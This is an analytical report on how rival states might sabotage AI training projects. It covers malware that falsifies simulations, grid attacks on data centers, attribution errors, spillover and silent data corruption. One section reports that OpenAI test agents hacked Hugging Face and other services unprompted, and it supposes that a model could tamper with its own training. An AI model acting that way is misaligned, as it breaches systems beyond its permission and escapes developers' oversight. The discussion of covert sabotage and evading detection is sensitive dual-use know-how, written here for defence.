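Antiy's main complaint is about SentinelOne's motive. SentinelOne presented its findings in April 2026, when a renewed American and Israeli war against Iran seemed possible, and Antiy calls the timing "psychological warfare" meant to frighten Iran. As evidence, it cites SentinelOne's government contracts and well-connected executives. These give SentinelOne an interest in pleasing Washington, but they don't show that anyone chose the date for its effect on Iran. Zetter Zero Day gives a more ordinary explanation for the timing. SentinelOne researcher Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade found the sample in 2019 but could not work out what it did until he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, used AI to analyse it.

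Antiy is right on one point, the relative timing of fast16 and Stuxnet. SentinelOne says fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, but that gap is measured from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Both projects were under way in 2005, and Zetter's Zero Day treats them as parts of one campaign against Iran.

The evidence for fast16's effect is the weakest part of the record. Inspectors at Natanz counted centrifuges and weighed uranium, but there is no comparable public record of failed simulations. The code covers up to ten versions of the software, and the only hint of how the victims reacted is that the attackers added at least one older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers noticed something odd, blamed the new release and went back to the old one, and that the attackers then added support for it. The attackers may equally have learned of another team that had never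 upgraded.

Albright believes fast16 "could have been very disruptive", because the engineers would have kept changing a design that had nothing wrong with it. He doubts that the false results ever reached real hardware, which makes the collapsing bridges and dams in Antiy's account look far-fetched. Iranian documents show that the weapons programme already had design problems and gaps in knowledge before 2003, and Albright thinks these probably persisted, so even a full record of the programme's delays would not show how many of them fast16 caused.

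fast16 is therefore good evidence that sabotage of this kind can stay hidden, with one qualification. The code went unexplained in public for two decades, and when SentinelOne published, only one antivirus program on VirusTotal flagged the main file, although it had been there for almost ten years. The false results may have had a much shorter life. The component that produced them cannot run on Windows 7, released in 2009, or anything later, and nobody outside knows whether the victims found it.

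### Recomputation as a defence

SentinelOne points out that the victims could have detected fast16's tampering by repeating a calculation on a separate system. A computer that had never been connected to the network and had a clean copy of LS-DYNA would have given the correct answer, and the difference would have been large enough to notice. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter Zero Day that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers, so the engineers probably never thought of sabotage.

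Engineers often test a simulation on a problem whose answer they know from experiment. That would not have revealed fast16, which altered only full-scale detonation runs, and only above a density that ordinary experiments never reach. Switching from LS-DYNA to AUTODYN on the same network would not have given correct results either, because the attackers had targeted both programs. Comparing the results might still have exposed the tampering, because the size of the error differed between versions, so two versions running the same problem could have disagreed by more than usual.

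AI developers can check their work more easily than a secret weapons project, which cannot readily set off a bomb to test its simulations. Developers cannot know in advance what a model's weights should be, but they can test the model partway through training on questions with known answers. A bad score shows that something is wrong with the model but not what, so developers might blame the training data or the design, much as fast16's victims may have blamed the software release.

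Recomputation also takes far more computing power in AI. Repeating a whole training run would take as much as the original, so a developer would have to repeat a random sample of steps on machines the attacker had not reached. If the attacker corrupts a fraction *f* of the steps and the developer repeats *n* of them, the chance of missing every corrupted step is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one step in 100 is corrupted, repeating 300 steps would catch the tampering about 95 percent of the time. If one in 10,000 is corrupted, the developer would have to repeat about 30,000 steps for the same chance, although tampering that rare might do little harm unless each change was large. This holds only if the developer can tell corrupted steps from accidental hardware errors and the small rounding differences that normally arise between machines.

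The second system also has to be independent. fast16 defeated checks on a second computer by spreading to it over the network the two machines shared. Two AI sites on separate networks may still install the same software from one supplier, and if the attacker has corrupted that software, both sites will compute the same wrong answer.

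## Cyberattacks on power grids and what they imply for data centers

A saboteur who cannot get inside a training cluster could try to cut off its electricity. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* includes attacks on power plants near data centers, and Russian hackers have blacked out parts of Ukraine at least three times. The blackouts with published durations lasted hours, and a well-equipped data center can cope with outages that long better than most nearby electricity users can.

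| Attack | Who lost power | For how long | How power returned | Physical damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | Engineers closed switches by hand | Small communication devices, hard drives |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Users of about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity | Just over an hour | Operators switched it back on | None known |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Not published | Not published | Not published | None known from the hack; missiles struck the same city |
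| Poland, December 2025 | No consumers, as far as is known | – | Staff recovered one plant after a short outage | Controllers at wind and solar farms |
| Caracas, January 2026 | Parts of the city | Disputed; over a day in some areas | Disputed; partly through repairs | At least three substations, from gunfire or explosives |

### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect power lines at a substation. Hackers attacked three regional companies at about the same time and opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). To make recovery harder, they also flooded one company's call centre with calls, ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations,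 and scheduled the backup power for phone systems and data centers to switch off. The backup power shutdown should worry an AI developer most, because it means the attackers had planned for backup power and could disable it.

Opening a breaker cuts the power but does not damage the line, so the companies could restore power by sending engineers to close the breakers by hand. This took six hours by that account, though elsewhere Idaho National Laboratory gives less than four, perhaps because the companies recovered at different speeds. Two months later, they still could not operate the breakers remotely. This was inconvenient, but it presumably also prevented the hackers from repeating the attack.

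SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, examined the attack soon afterwards. Their *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) recommends judging an outage by how many customers it affects and how long full recovery takes, and rates this one's impact on the Ukrainian grid as a whole as low. The malware on the companies' computers could not have caused the blackout alone. The hackers cut the power through the companies' own control software, after long study of how each company worked. Their first emails to staff probably went out in May 2014, which would mean they prepared for about 19 months to cause an outage of a few hours.

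A year later, hackers attacked a single substation near Kyiv with malware that opened the breakers automatically at a preset time. This was a transmission substation, which supplies the regional networks, so losing one site cut the capital's electricity consumption by about a fifth, according to CCDCOE's case summary *Industroyer*. An hour later the operators could "simply switch the power back on", according to Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*.

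The outage lasted an hour, which seems short for such elaborate malware. Dragos, an industrial security company, at first thought the attack might have been a trial run. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that Dragos researcher Joe Slowik later proposed that the attackers wanted to damage equipment. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current gets too high. If it had worked, the operators might have damaged their own equipment by restoring the power, and the outage could have lasted months. The attempt failed because of mistakes in the code, and Slowik adds that other safeguards might have prevented the damage anyway. The attackers probably did try to cause a long blackout, but the case doesn't show that such an attack can succeed.

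Russia's full-scale invasion changed how its hackers worked. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) describes an attempt in April 2022 to black out a regional provider with a newer version of the 2016 malware. Six months later, Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, caused an outage on the day missiles began hitting infrastructure across Ukraine. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the hackers may have needed as little as two months to develop the part of the attack that caused the outage, far less time than in 2015. They may then have waited up to three weeks for the right moment to use it.

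Proska and colleagues, who investigated the attack for the security company Mandiant, lacked the evidence to say whether the hackers and the missile crews had coordinated. They also do not say how many people lost power or for how long, and The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) describes the outage only as "temporary". The case shows that grid attacks have become quicker to prepare, but it gives no sign that they now cause longer outages or more damage.

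### Poland, 2025

The attackers in Poland tried to destroy equipment and data but failed to cause a blackout. On December 29, 2025, during a cold spell with snowstorms, they damaged controllers at about 30 wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national cyber response team, found that grid companies lost remote contact with the farms but the farms kept generating power. Even if all of them had stopped, the national grid would have remained stable because they supplied too little of its power. The attackers also tried to erase data at a plant that heats nearly half a million homes and businesses, but security software blocked them.

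CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August that hackers had managed to shut down the steam turbine and water treatment system at a smaller plant. Staff reacted quickly, the outage was short, and the 50,000 residents who depend on the plant kept their heat. This is the case most like an attack on a data center with its own power station, and it suggests that people on site make a big difference. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the hackers had got in, so a data center owner might restart its turbines long before it knew whether they were safe.

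### Two accounts of the Caracas blackout

American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on January 3, 2026. President Trump said afterwards that the city's lights were "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". Unnamed officials then told the *New York Times* that hackers had cut the power and could restore it within minutes. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* reports that most residents noticed little, according to the officials, but that some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was captured had no power for up to 36 hours. SC Media's summary of the article gives "up to three days", which looks like a copying error.

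There is also plenty of evidence of gunfire at the grid. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) describes videos and photographs of bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil at two substations, and of fires at a third, in the Fuerte Tiuna military complex. Power engineers and military experts who reviewed them said this damage could explain the outages without any hacking. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm in wars, reproduces a statement that the state power company, Corpoelec, issued the day after the raid, listing more than 40 areas still without electricity, including Fuerte Tiuna.

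In Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), former cyber officer Gary Barlet gave two technical reasons to suspect hacking. The lights went out at once, without flickering, and several substations had power again within two hours, which he thought was too soon if someone had bombed them. But a fast recovery does not prove that the equipment was intact, because engineers can sometimes send power around a broken substation. The energy ministry said that the damaged Panamericana substation supplied the Caricuao district, yet Corpoelec had restored power there by the next day. J. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that spies or local accomplices could also have flipped switches by hand.

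The longest outages were near the base, where the physical damage was, and officials do not deny this. The two accounts differ on the rest of the city. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer, told CyberScoop that her team there saw no widespread blackout and very few places where power returned within minutes. Hackers may have caused some brief outages, perhaps to help aircraft get through, but the public evidence for this comes almost entirely from officials who would like the operation to look precise. Venezuela's government also has reasons to emphasise the damage, though outsiders can check its videos.

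This uncertainty may never be resolved. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether American hackers contributed reconnaissance, disruption or both. In *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*, Matishak (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director crediting cyber operations with the intelligence that located Maduro, which is a separate task from cutting the power.

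The Caracas blackout is weak evidence that hacking the grid could stop an AI project, even if the officials are right. They describe a cyberattack whose effects most people noticed for only minutes. The areas that stayed dark for more than a day were near substations that someone had physically wrecked.

### What a short blackout does to a training cluster

Data centers usually have batteries and diesel generators in case of a power cut. The batteries take over immediately and last for some minutes, which gives the generators time to start. The generators can then run often for a day or two before they need more fuel. A data center with both could probably have kept working through any of the Ukrainian blackouts whose length is known, unless the attackers had also got into its backup systems.

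A training cluster may have less protection than that. Generators for hundreds of megawatts are expensive, and stopping a training run doesn't cut off any customers, as shutting down a bank's computers would. A developer might reasonably provide backup power for the storage, the network and some of the cooling, and let the chips lose power.

A few minutes of battery power can be enough for an orderly shutdown, in which the software saves a checkpoint before the chips turn off. Restarting takes longer. Staff have to restore cooling and networking before the chips, switch the chips on in groups to avoid a sudden surge in demand, replace parts that fail during startup, and check that the machines can communicate. The software then loads the checkpoint and resumes from that point.

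Suppose the grid fails for an hour with no orderly shutdown, the last checkpoint is an hour old, and the restart takes six hours. The developer loses eight hours, most of them after power returns. An attacker could repeat the blackout, but by then the power company would be looking for the intruders, and the developer could rent generators.

Some developers depend less on the grid. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines at its first large cluster in Memphis because it could not get enough grid power quickly. If a site can run entirely on its own turbines, a blackout in the surrounding city does not affect it. An attacker would instead target the turbines, their control systems or the gas supply. *ЦОД как оружие* (ServerNews, 2026) explains that a training cluster can also disturb the grid, because its power demand can jump by tens of megawatts as its chips alternate between calculating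 and exchanging data.

### When the delay could last months

To cause a longer delay, the attacker has to break something the owner cannot quickly replace. Large transformers, which reduce the high voltage of transmission lines to a level the site can use, are the obvious candidates because manufacturers mostly build them to order. By 2025, buyers of the largest units often had to wait two years or more. A developer with no spare could be unable to power thousands of undamaged chips.

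That is the worst case, however. Big sites tend to have several transformers, so losing one might reduce the available power without stopping all work. The developer could also buy a used transformer, or resume the job from its checkpoint at another data center with enough suitable chips.

Cooling equipment is similar. Chips slow down or switch themselves off when they get too hot, so a pump that stops for an hour interrupts work but probably ruins few chips. Wrecked pumps and chillers are a bigger problem, because a new industrial chiller can take months to arrive. The owner may be able to rent one or run part of the cluster in the meantime.

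None of the grid attacks in the table is known to have destroyed a large transformer through code. The hackers in Ukraine and Poland ruined controllers, communication devices and hard drives, which are much easier to replace. Stuxnet did break machinery, but only after years of preparation. To set a rival back by months, a saboteur would have to physically damage equipment such as a transformer or a chiller. Slowik thinks hackers tried and failed to cause this kind of damage near Kyiv in 2016.

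### Who else loses power

A power company's "customer" is usually a household or a business, so the 225,000 customers who lost power in Ukraine in 2015 meant a larger number of people. An attack on the grid can affect people who aren't its target. Homes, shops, water pumps and phone masts near a data center may draw on the same substations, and many have no backup power. A blackout of a few hours might leave them without electricity while the data center runs on diesel.

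Longer blackouts can kill people. In 2019, a power failure hit at least 18 of Venezuela's states, and RUSI cites reports that 26 people died, six of them children, as hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running. Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed a fire that destroyed major transmission lines after years of poor maintenance. The case shows what a blackout long enough to exhaust a data center's fuel might do to everyone else, though it isn't evidence of what hackers can do. The timing of the Polish attack is troubling for the same reason, because it came during a snowstorm and its targets included a plant that heats nearly half a million homes and businesses.

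Very large data centers often have their own substation, and an attacker who opened only the breakers there might affect nobody else. The attackers in Ukraine were able to control individual breakers. But an engineer can drive to a single substation and close its breakers by hand, so an attack this precise would also be the easiest to undo. To cut the cluster's power for longer without breaking equipment, the attacker would have to disrupt so much of the grid that repair crews could not keep up, and most of the harm would then fall on people with no connection to the AI project.

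The attacker may not be able to choose how far the blackout spreads. RUSI notes that a neglected grid is easier to attack but harder to attack in a controlled way, because one failure can set off other, unplanned ones. Interfering with the cluster's own computers also has side effects, especially if the developer rents part of the site to other companies, but it does not cut power to hospitals. A blackout that reached the public would also be much harder to pass off as an engineering fault inside the project, and would give the victim a stronger case for calling it a use of force.

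## Attribution errors and spillover in past operations

Investigators have traced many of the best-known cyberattacks to a state, though governments often took months or years to say so publicly. Some of those attacks also did a lot of harm outside the target country. A state that sabotaged an AI project would face both problems, and AI adds two new ways to blame the wrong party.

### From clues to a named state

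According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), US investigators first study the malware and the attackers' methods, then look for the infrastructure behind them, such as the servers that sent the malware its commands. They also ask who had a reason to attack the victim. Government agencies can add secret intelligence, such as intercepted communications, which security companies usually lack.

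Technical clues can link an attack to a known group of hackers. Rupp and Paulus (2023), who compared 164 public accusations by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, stress that such clues do not by themselves show which government was responsible. Identifying the government also takes intelligence and some political judgement. In *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, for example, the UK government reported its cyber security agency's finding that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was "almost certainly responsible" for a series of attacks. The government judged from this and "the broader context" that the Kremlin was responsible. That inference was easy because the GRU is part of the Russian state, but it is much harder when the hackers are criminals or contractors whom a government may or may not control.

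American investigators usually attach a level of confidence to their findings. High confidence means they see no reasonable doubt or viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is convincing but alternatives are possible, and low confidence means it points to one actor but has large gaps. In the British system, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent. Rupp and Paulus found that governments rarely publish their level of confidence, and they often withhold the evidence because it could reveal their sources.

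The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) lists nine operations by the GRU unit known as Sandworm, with the dates of each operation and the public response to it. The responses came 4 to 50 months after the operations, with a median of 8 months. The table shows six of the nine operations, plus the Viasat attack.

| Operation | Date | Britain publicly blamed Russia | Gap |
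|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Viasat's satellite internet service | February 2022 | May 2022 | 75 days |
| Attacks on Georgian websites and broadcasters | October 2019 | February 2020 | 4 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018 | 8 months |
| BadRabbit ransomware | October 2017 | October 2018 | 12 months |
| Olympic Destroyer | February 2018 | October 2020 | 32 months |
| Kyiv blackout | December 2016 | February 2020 | 38 months |
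| Ukrainian blackout | December 2015 | February 2020 | 50 months |

These dates show only when Britain made its attributions public. Its officials may have been sure much earlier and waited for allies or a useful moment. Still, *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a tenfold speed-up in AI research, and at that pace an eight-month delay would cover more than six years of ordinary progress. A victim would probably have to choose its response before it had a case it could show to anyone else.

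### The false clues in Olympic Destroyer

On February 9, 2018, the day the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware wiped data from computers connected with the Games. Its victims included two hotels, the French IT company Atos and a maker of software for ski resorts, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*. Within days, researchers had associated features of the code with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

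The best clue to who made Olympic Destroyer pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program they build, listing the tools and versions used. In the part of the malware that erased files, this record was identical to one in Lazarus malware, and SecurityWeek reports that it matched no other file in the database of the security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky's researchers leaned toward Lazarus at first, but changed their minds after visiting a victim in South Korea, where the apparent motive and some of the methods did not fit the group.

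The researchers then compared the record with the program it was supposed to describe. The record listed an old version of the tools, but the program contained code that only the 2010 version produces, according to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site. Someone had copied the record from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found a second copy of the malware, apparently built in a hurry after the attack on the hotels, in which the attackers seem to have forgotten to fake the record.

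Experts soon recognized this forgery, but that only cleared Lazarus and did not identify the real attackers. In October 2020, Britain publicly blamed the GRU and said its hackers had posed as North Koreans and Chinese. The same day, the US Department of Justice announced charges against six GRU officers in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020).

Similar code can also mislead investigators when nobody has planted it. Cisco Talos, another security research group, points out that unrelated hackers, like other programmers, often borrow code from the same sources.

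Kaspersky's researchers re-examined the evidence on Olympic Destroyer partly because the motive seemed wrong. Checking for a motive would be less useful after an attack on a leading AI project, since several states would have one. A country in third place could attack the leader and plant clues that pointed to the country in second. Researchers discovered the false clues in Olympic Destroyer, but outsiders cannot know how many other forgeries have worked.

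### How NotPetya spread

In June 2017, the GRU hid malware in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how the malware then copied itself from network to network without human help. It looked like ransomware, but it kept no record of the keys needed to unlock the victims' files, so its purpose was to destroy.

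About 80 percent of the systems affected by the NotPetya malware were in Ukraine, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *NotPetya (2017)*. The malware reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The drug maker Merck lost about $670 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. The eight companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied lost about $1.8 billion in total.

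The customers of those eight firms lost roughly four times as much, an estimated $7.3 billion. Crosignani and colleagues calculated this by comparing the customers' profits with those of similar firms that had no supplier among the eight. Customers with few alternative suppliers bore most of the loss. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion, according to EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents.

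NotPetya spread so far because the attackers got in through software that firms across a whole country shared, and let the malware copy itself without checking whose computer it was on. Unlike Stuxnet, it did damage wherever it spread, and its victims included Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed to the infected Russian computers. Those infections were a poor defence, because malware that spreads regardless of country will sometimes hit its makers' own side. Britain and then the United States still blamed Russia.

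### The attack on Viasat

About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says that the hackers broke into the network used to manage customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect. Several thousand customers in Ukraine lost service, as did tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

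The affected customers all depended on the same consumer section of the network. Government customers whom Viasat managed directly used a different section on the same satellite and kept their connections. Viasat describes the commands as targeted, which suggests that the attackers could have spared modems outside Ukraine but made no effort to, though the company does not say so.

The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote links to 5,800 wind turbines. By April 19, almost eight weeks later, it had reconnected more than 95 percent of them, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022). The outage of "several weeks" mentioned in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* affected remote monitoring and control, and the turbines could still generate power, like the Polish wind farms in 2025. The modems were not physically damaged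 and could be restored with a factory reset, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was often quicker.

On May 10, the European Union blamed Russia in a declaration for its 27 members, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia joined it with similar statements, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022). Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022) was more specific, naming the Russian military. Rupp and Paulus note that joint attributions can draw on more information and carry more weight than an attribution by one government. However, these allies share intelligence, so their statements are not five independent findings.

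The invasion must also have made attribution much easier, since an attack on Ukraine's communications an hour before Russian troops crossed the border had one obvious suspect. Investigators of peacetime sabotage against an AI project would probably have no such clue.

### Who would share the damage to an AI project

NotPetya harmed hospitals in two ways. It infected some directly, including the Heritage Valley health system in Pennsylvania, which Good Morning America (2020) lists among the victims named in the American indictment. Other hospitals lost their cloud dictation and transcription service when the malware hit its provider, Nuance. An attack on AI infrastructure could spread harm by either route, and the attacker would need different safeguards for each.

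Sabotage code could spread through suppliers that many AI developers share. Many developers use the same open-source training software, and many buy their chips, along with the software that runs them, from Nvidia. A corrupted update from such a supplier might be the easiest way into a well-guarded cluster, as the tax software was into Ukrainian companies, but it could also reach the supplier's other customers, including developers in the attacker's own country. The attacker could make the code check where it was before acting, as Stuxnet did. That could be harder with AI clusters, because large ones can look much alike, while Stuxnet's target had an unusual arrangement of machines.

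An attack can disrupt other users of a shared service even if no malicious code spreads. If a developer rents part of a cloud site, an attack on the site's power, cooling or management systems may cut off the other tenants. If the developer trains new models on the chips that run its existing ones, stopping the training may also cut off customers abroad, including hospitals and banks. The results for NotPetya suggest that customers who could quickly switch to another model would lose little, while those who had built their systems around a single model might lose a great deal. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) adds that the affected firms got through 2017 partly by borrowing from banks, which NotPetya had not hit. An attack on a model that many banks used could hurt the lenders as well.

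Keeping systems separate limits spillover. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million to NotPetya, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems. An AI developer that kept its training systems separate from its customer services would protect its customers and let a careful saboteur disrupt training with less harm to bystanders.

If an attacker secretly degraded a model and the developer released it without noticing, customers would get worse answers from a service that seemed to work normally. The attacker would have little control over where those answers ended up. Neither NotPetya nor the Viasat attack caused harm in this way.

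### Training failures that look like sabotage

The victims of NotPetya knew they had been attacked and argued only about who was responsible. When a training run goes wrong, the developer first has to find out whether there was an attack at all. Unless investigators find the malware or traces of an intruder, an ordinary fault will usually remain a viable alternative explanation, so an attribution cannot meet the American definition of high confidence.

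A fairly good forensic test for sabotage would still raise many false alarms, because accidents are much more common than sabotage. Suppose sabotage causes 2 percent of serious failures, and the test flags 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of ordinary failures. Out of 1,000 failures, it would flag 18 of the 20 caused by sabotage and 49 of the 980 ordinary ones, so almost three in four alarms would be false. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the share of false alarms rises as sabotage gets rarer.

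People can also have reasons to blame a failure on an attack, as Maduro did when he blamed Venezuela's 2019 blackout on an American cyberattack. A company that had spent a fortune on a failed training run might likewise find it easier to tell investors about foreign sabotage than about its own mistake. The Congressional Research Service treats a victim's claim about who attacked it as conjecture and ranks it below even news reports based on unnamed officials. A government that expected sabotage might be less sceptical of such claims, and MAIM would lead governments to expect it.

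The opposite mistake is possible too. A developer used to glitches could explain away a real attack, as fast16's victims may have done.

### Intrusions that no government ordered

AI systems can now break into other people's computers without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of the month, OpenAI was still working out what else the agents had breached, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*.

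If agents like these broke into a foreign training cluster, investigators using the usual attribution methods could reach the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence. They might correctly trace the activity to a leading company's computers in a rival country. Because the company would have the skill to do it and its government would have a motive, they might then blame the government, even though nobody had ordered the attack. The government might not be able to correct the mistake quickly if the company itself did not yet know what had happened. Similarly, within a single project, a developer might mistake its own model's tampering for the work of a foreign spy.

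A state that had ordered an intrusion could use the same confusion to blame a runaway model. The developer's records of what its agents did would be the best evidence either way, but the victim would have to trust a company in a rival country to hand over the complete records.

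## What engineering measurements show about disrupted training runs

The delay a saboteur can cause depends largely on how fast the developer notices a problem and restores a clean checkpoint. Developers have plenty of practice at this because something in a large training cluster breaks every few hours even without sabotage. Their failure logs are a fair guide to how long a crash delays training, but experiments with faulty chips are a better guide to covert sabotage, in which the cluster keeps running but the model comes out worse.

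### What a crash costs

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of that run, about one every three hours, and attributes roughly 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and only three of the interruptions required much work from staff.

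ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has since done better on a smaller cluster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 chips whose useful time peaked at 97 percent. When a machine fails, the company's software replaces it with a ready spare and restarts the job. After the most common kind of chip error, this took 93 seconds on average. The software can also save a checkpoint at every training step while slowing the run by less than one percent, so a crash can lose less than an hour of work.

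Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a job on 100,000 chips at Meta suffers a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to ten minutes, which left eight for training, or 44 percent of the time. They then split the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that only the group with the broken chip has to restart. This cut the pause to three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

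A saboteur who only crashes such a cluster gains very little for the effort of breaking into a guarded data center. If each crash wastes ten minutes, it would take 144 extra crashes to delay the developer by one day, and at three minutes each it would take 480. Spread over a month, 144 extra crashes might not stand out, since the cluster already fails about 80 times a day, but the developer would lose only one day that month.

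If the owner suspects an intruder and keeps the cluster switched off, as Japan did with Fugaku, that reaction could do more damage than the crash. By contrast, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a failure that was handled automatically. A job went silent one evening in May 2026 with no error message. Monitoring software waited 30 minutes, stopped the job, swapped out one machine without establishing whether it was at fault, and restarted the job two seconds later. Automatic recovery keeps delays short, but it also means that nobody looks closely at most failures, which helps an attacker go unnoticed.

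These logs are a poor guide to deliberate attacks on power or cooling. Salpekar and colleagues counted 678 interruptions in training on about 32,000 chips, and cooling problems caused only two of them. Both were accidents, and someone who sabotaged the chillers could do far more harm.

### Silent data corruption

Sometimes a chip computes a wrong result and reports no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It often comes from a manufacturing defect or from wear, and it may appear only at certain temperatures or with certain numbers. Meta puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, so a cluster of 100,000 chips might contain around a hundred faulty ones.

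Because the chips pool their results at every step, one bad value can affect all of them. If the value is so far off that the software can no longer treat it as a number, the run may stop, and engineers know that something is wrong. If the value looks plausible, training continues. According to Meta, the effects can take weeks or months to notice because the cluster still seems to be making progress.

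Tracing the fault to a machine is also slow. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions in the 32,000-chip training run to silent corruption and similar numerical errors. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of tests to find the machines behind one such fault, which appeared only with certain types of data.

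These cases are probably the closest thing in the logs to covert sabotage of a training run. But they include only corruption that engineers found, so the true average time to discovery must be longer than the average in the logs.

### Experiments with faulty chips

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examines what silent corruption does to a model. Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for it, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. Their software made all healthy machines produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference within a pair had to come from the fault.

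The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training data, was almost identical on the healthy and faulty machines. The models' weights drifted apart, but different weights can work equally well. When Ma and colleagues gave an existing model further training on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from the healthy machines. Their answers differed from those of the healthy machines' models by no more than reshuffling the training data would cause.

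The one exception was a model from a faulty machine that scored zero on a reading test on which the healthy version scored 91 percent. Its loss had jumped near the end of training, too late to recover. Models on two other faulty machines had similar jumps earlier and ended up fine. Each model in this study trained entirely on one machine, so the faults had more influence than they would in a large cluster, where thousands of healthy machines also contribute.

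Faulty machines are rare, so other researchers imitate them. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the design of an Nvidia chip and reproduced the resulting errors in 7,664 training runs. Each run used 16 chips, one of which behaved as if it were faulty. Between 57 and 76 percent of the runs finished with a model whose text prediction was within one percent of normal. The others crashed or produced a worse model. Errors made no measurable difference to prediction when they affected one percent of training steps or fewer, but they did harm once they affected five percent. Some models that predicted text normally still did worse on reading tests, so these figures somewhat overstate the share of unharmed runs.

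To look for serious harm, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on a single chip and introduced errors into the calculations that had proved most sensitive. Faults occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the models were only as good as fault-free models had been after 6,000 to 7,000, so the faults had wasted 30 to 40 percent of the training.

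In the same experiment, Altenbernd and colleagues had the software watch for unusually sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and repeat any suspicious step. The resulting models were as good as the healthy ones, and training ran only about one percent slower. However, the researchers had switched the faults off during the repeated steps, which a saboteur would not do. A small, steady error like the ones fast16 introduced might also cause no sudden change for the software to detect.

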